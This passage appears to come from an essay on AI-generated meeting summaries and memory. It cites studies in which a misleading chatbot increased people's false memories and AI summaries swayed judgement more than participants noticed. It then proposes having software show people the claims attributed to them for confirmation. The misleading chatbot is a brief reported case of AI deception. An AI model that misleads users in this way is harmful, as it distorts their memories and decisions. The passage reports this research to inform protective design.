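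Other experiments come closer to conversations. In *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), 180 people read an article. A misleading summary of it increased their false memories, and a misleading chatbot that discussed it with them increased them more. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) asked people whether an idea had been their own or the AI's. They were right 92.4% of the time when they had worked without AI, but only 37.7% of the time when they had used AI to come up with ideas and then developed them alone. This misattribution was between a person and a machine, and remembering which of two colleagues made a remark could be easier or harder.

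Warning people that AI makes mistakes may not help much. Participants in *First Impressions* (2026) said they trusted user reviews more than AI summaries, but the summaries were the stronger influence about twice as often as participants said they were. The participants were already sceptical, but didn't notice how much the summaries had affected their judgement.

A colleague who missed the discussion can't check the summary from memory and can only follow the links. The person named in a claim is better placed to object, so the software could send people the promises and approvals listed under their names before anyone else sees them. Given the memory experiments, the request should show Lena her own message first and the proposed summary line below it, rather than only ask, "You approved a March launch, correct?" She would need only a few seconds to reject the line after reading "I have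 approved nothing yet." If she doesn't reply, the software should mark the claim as unconfirmed.
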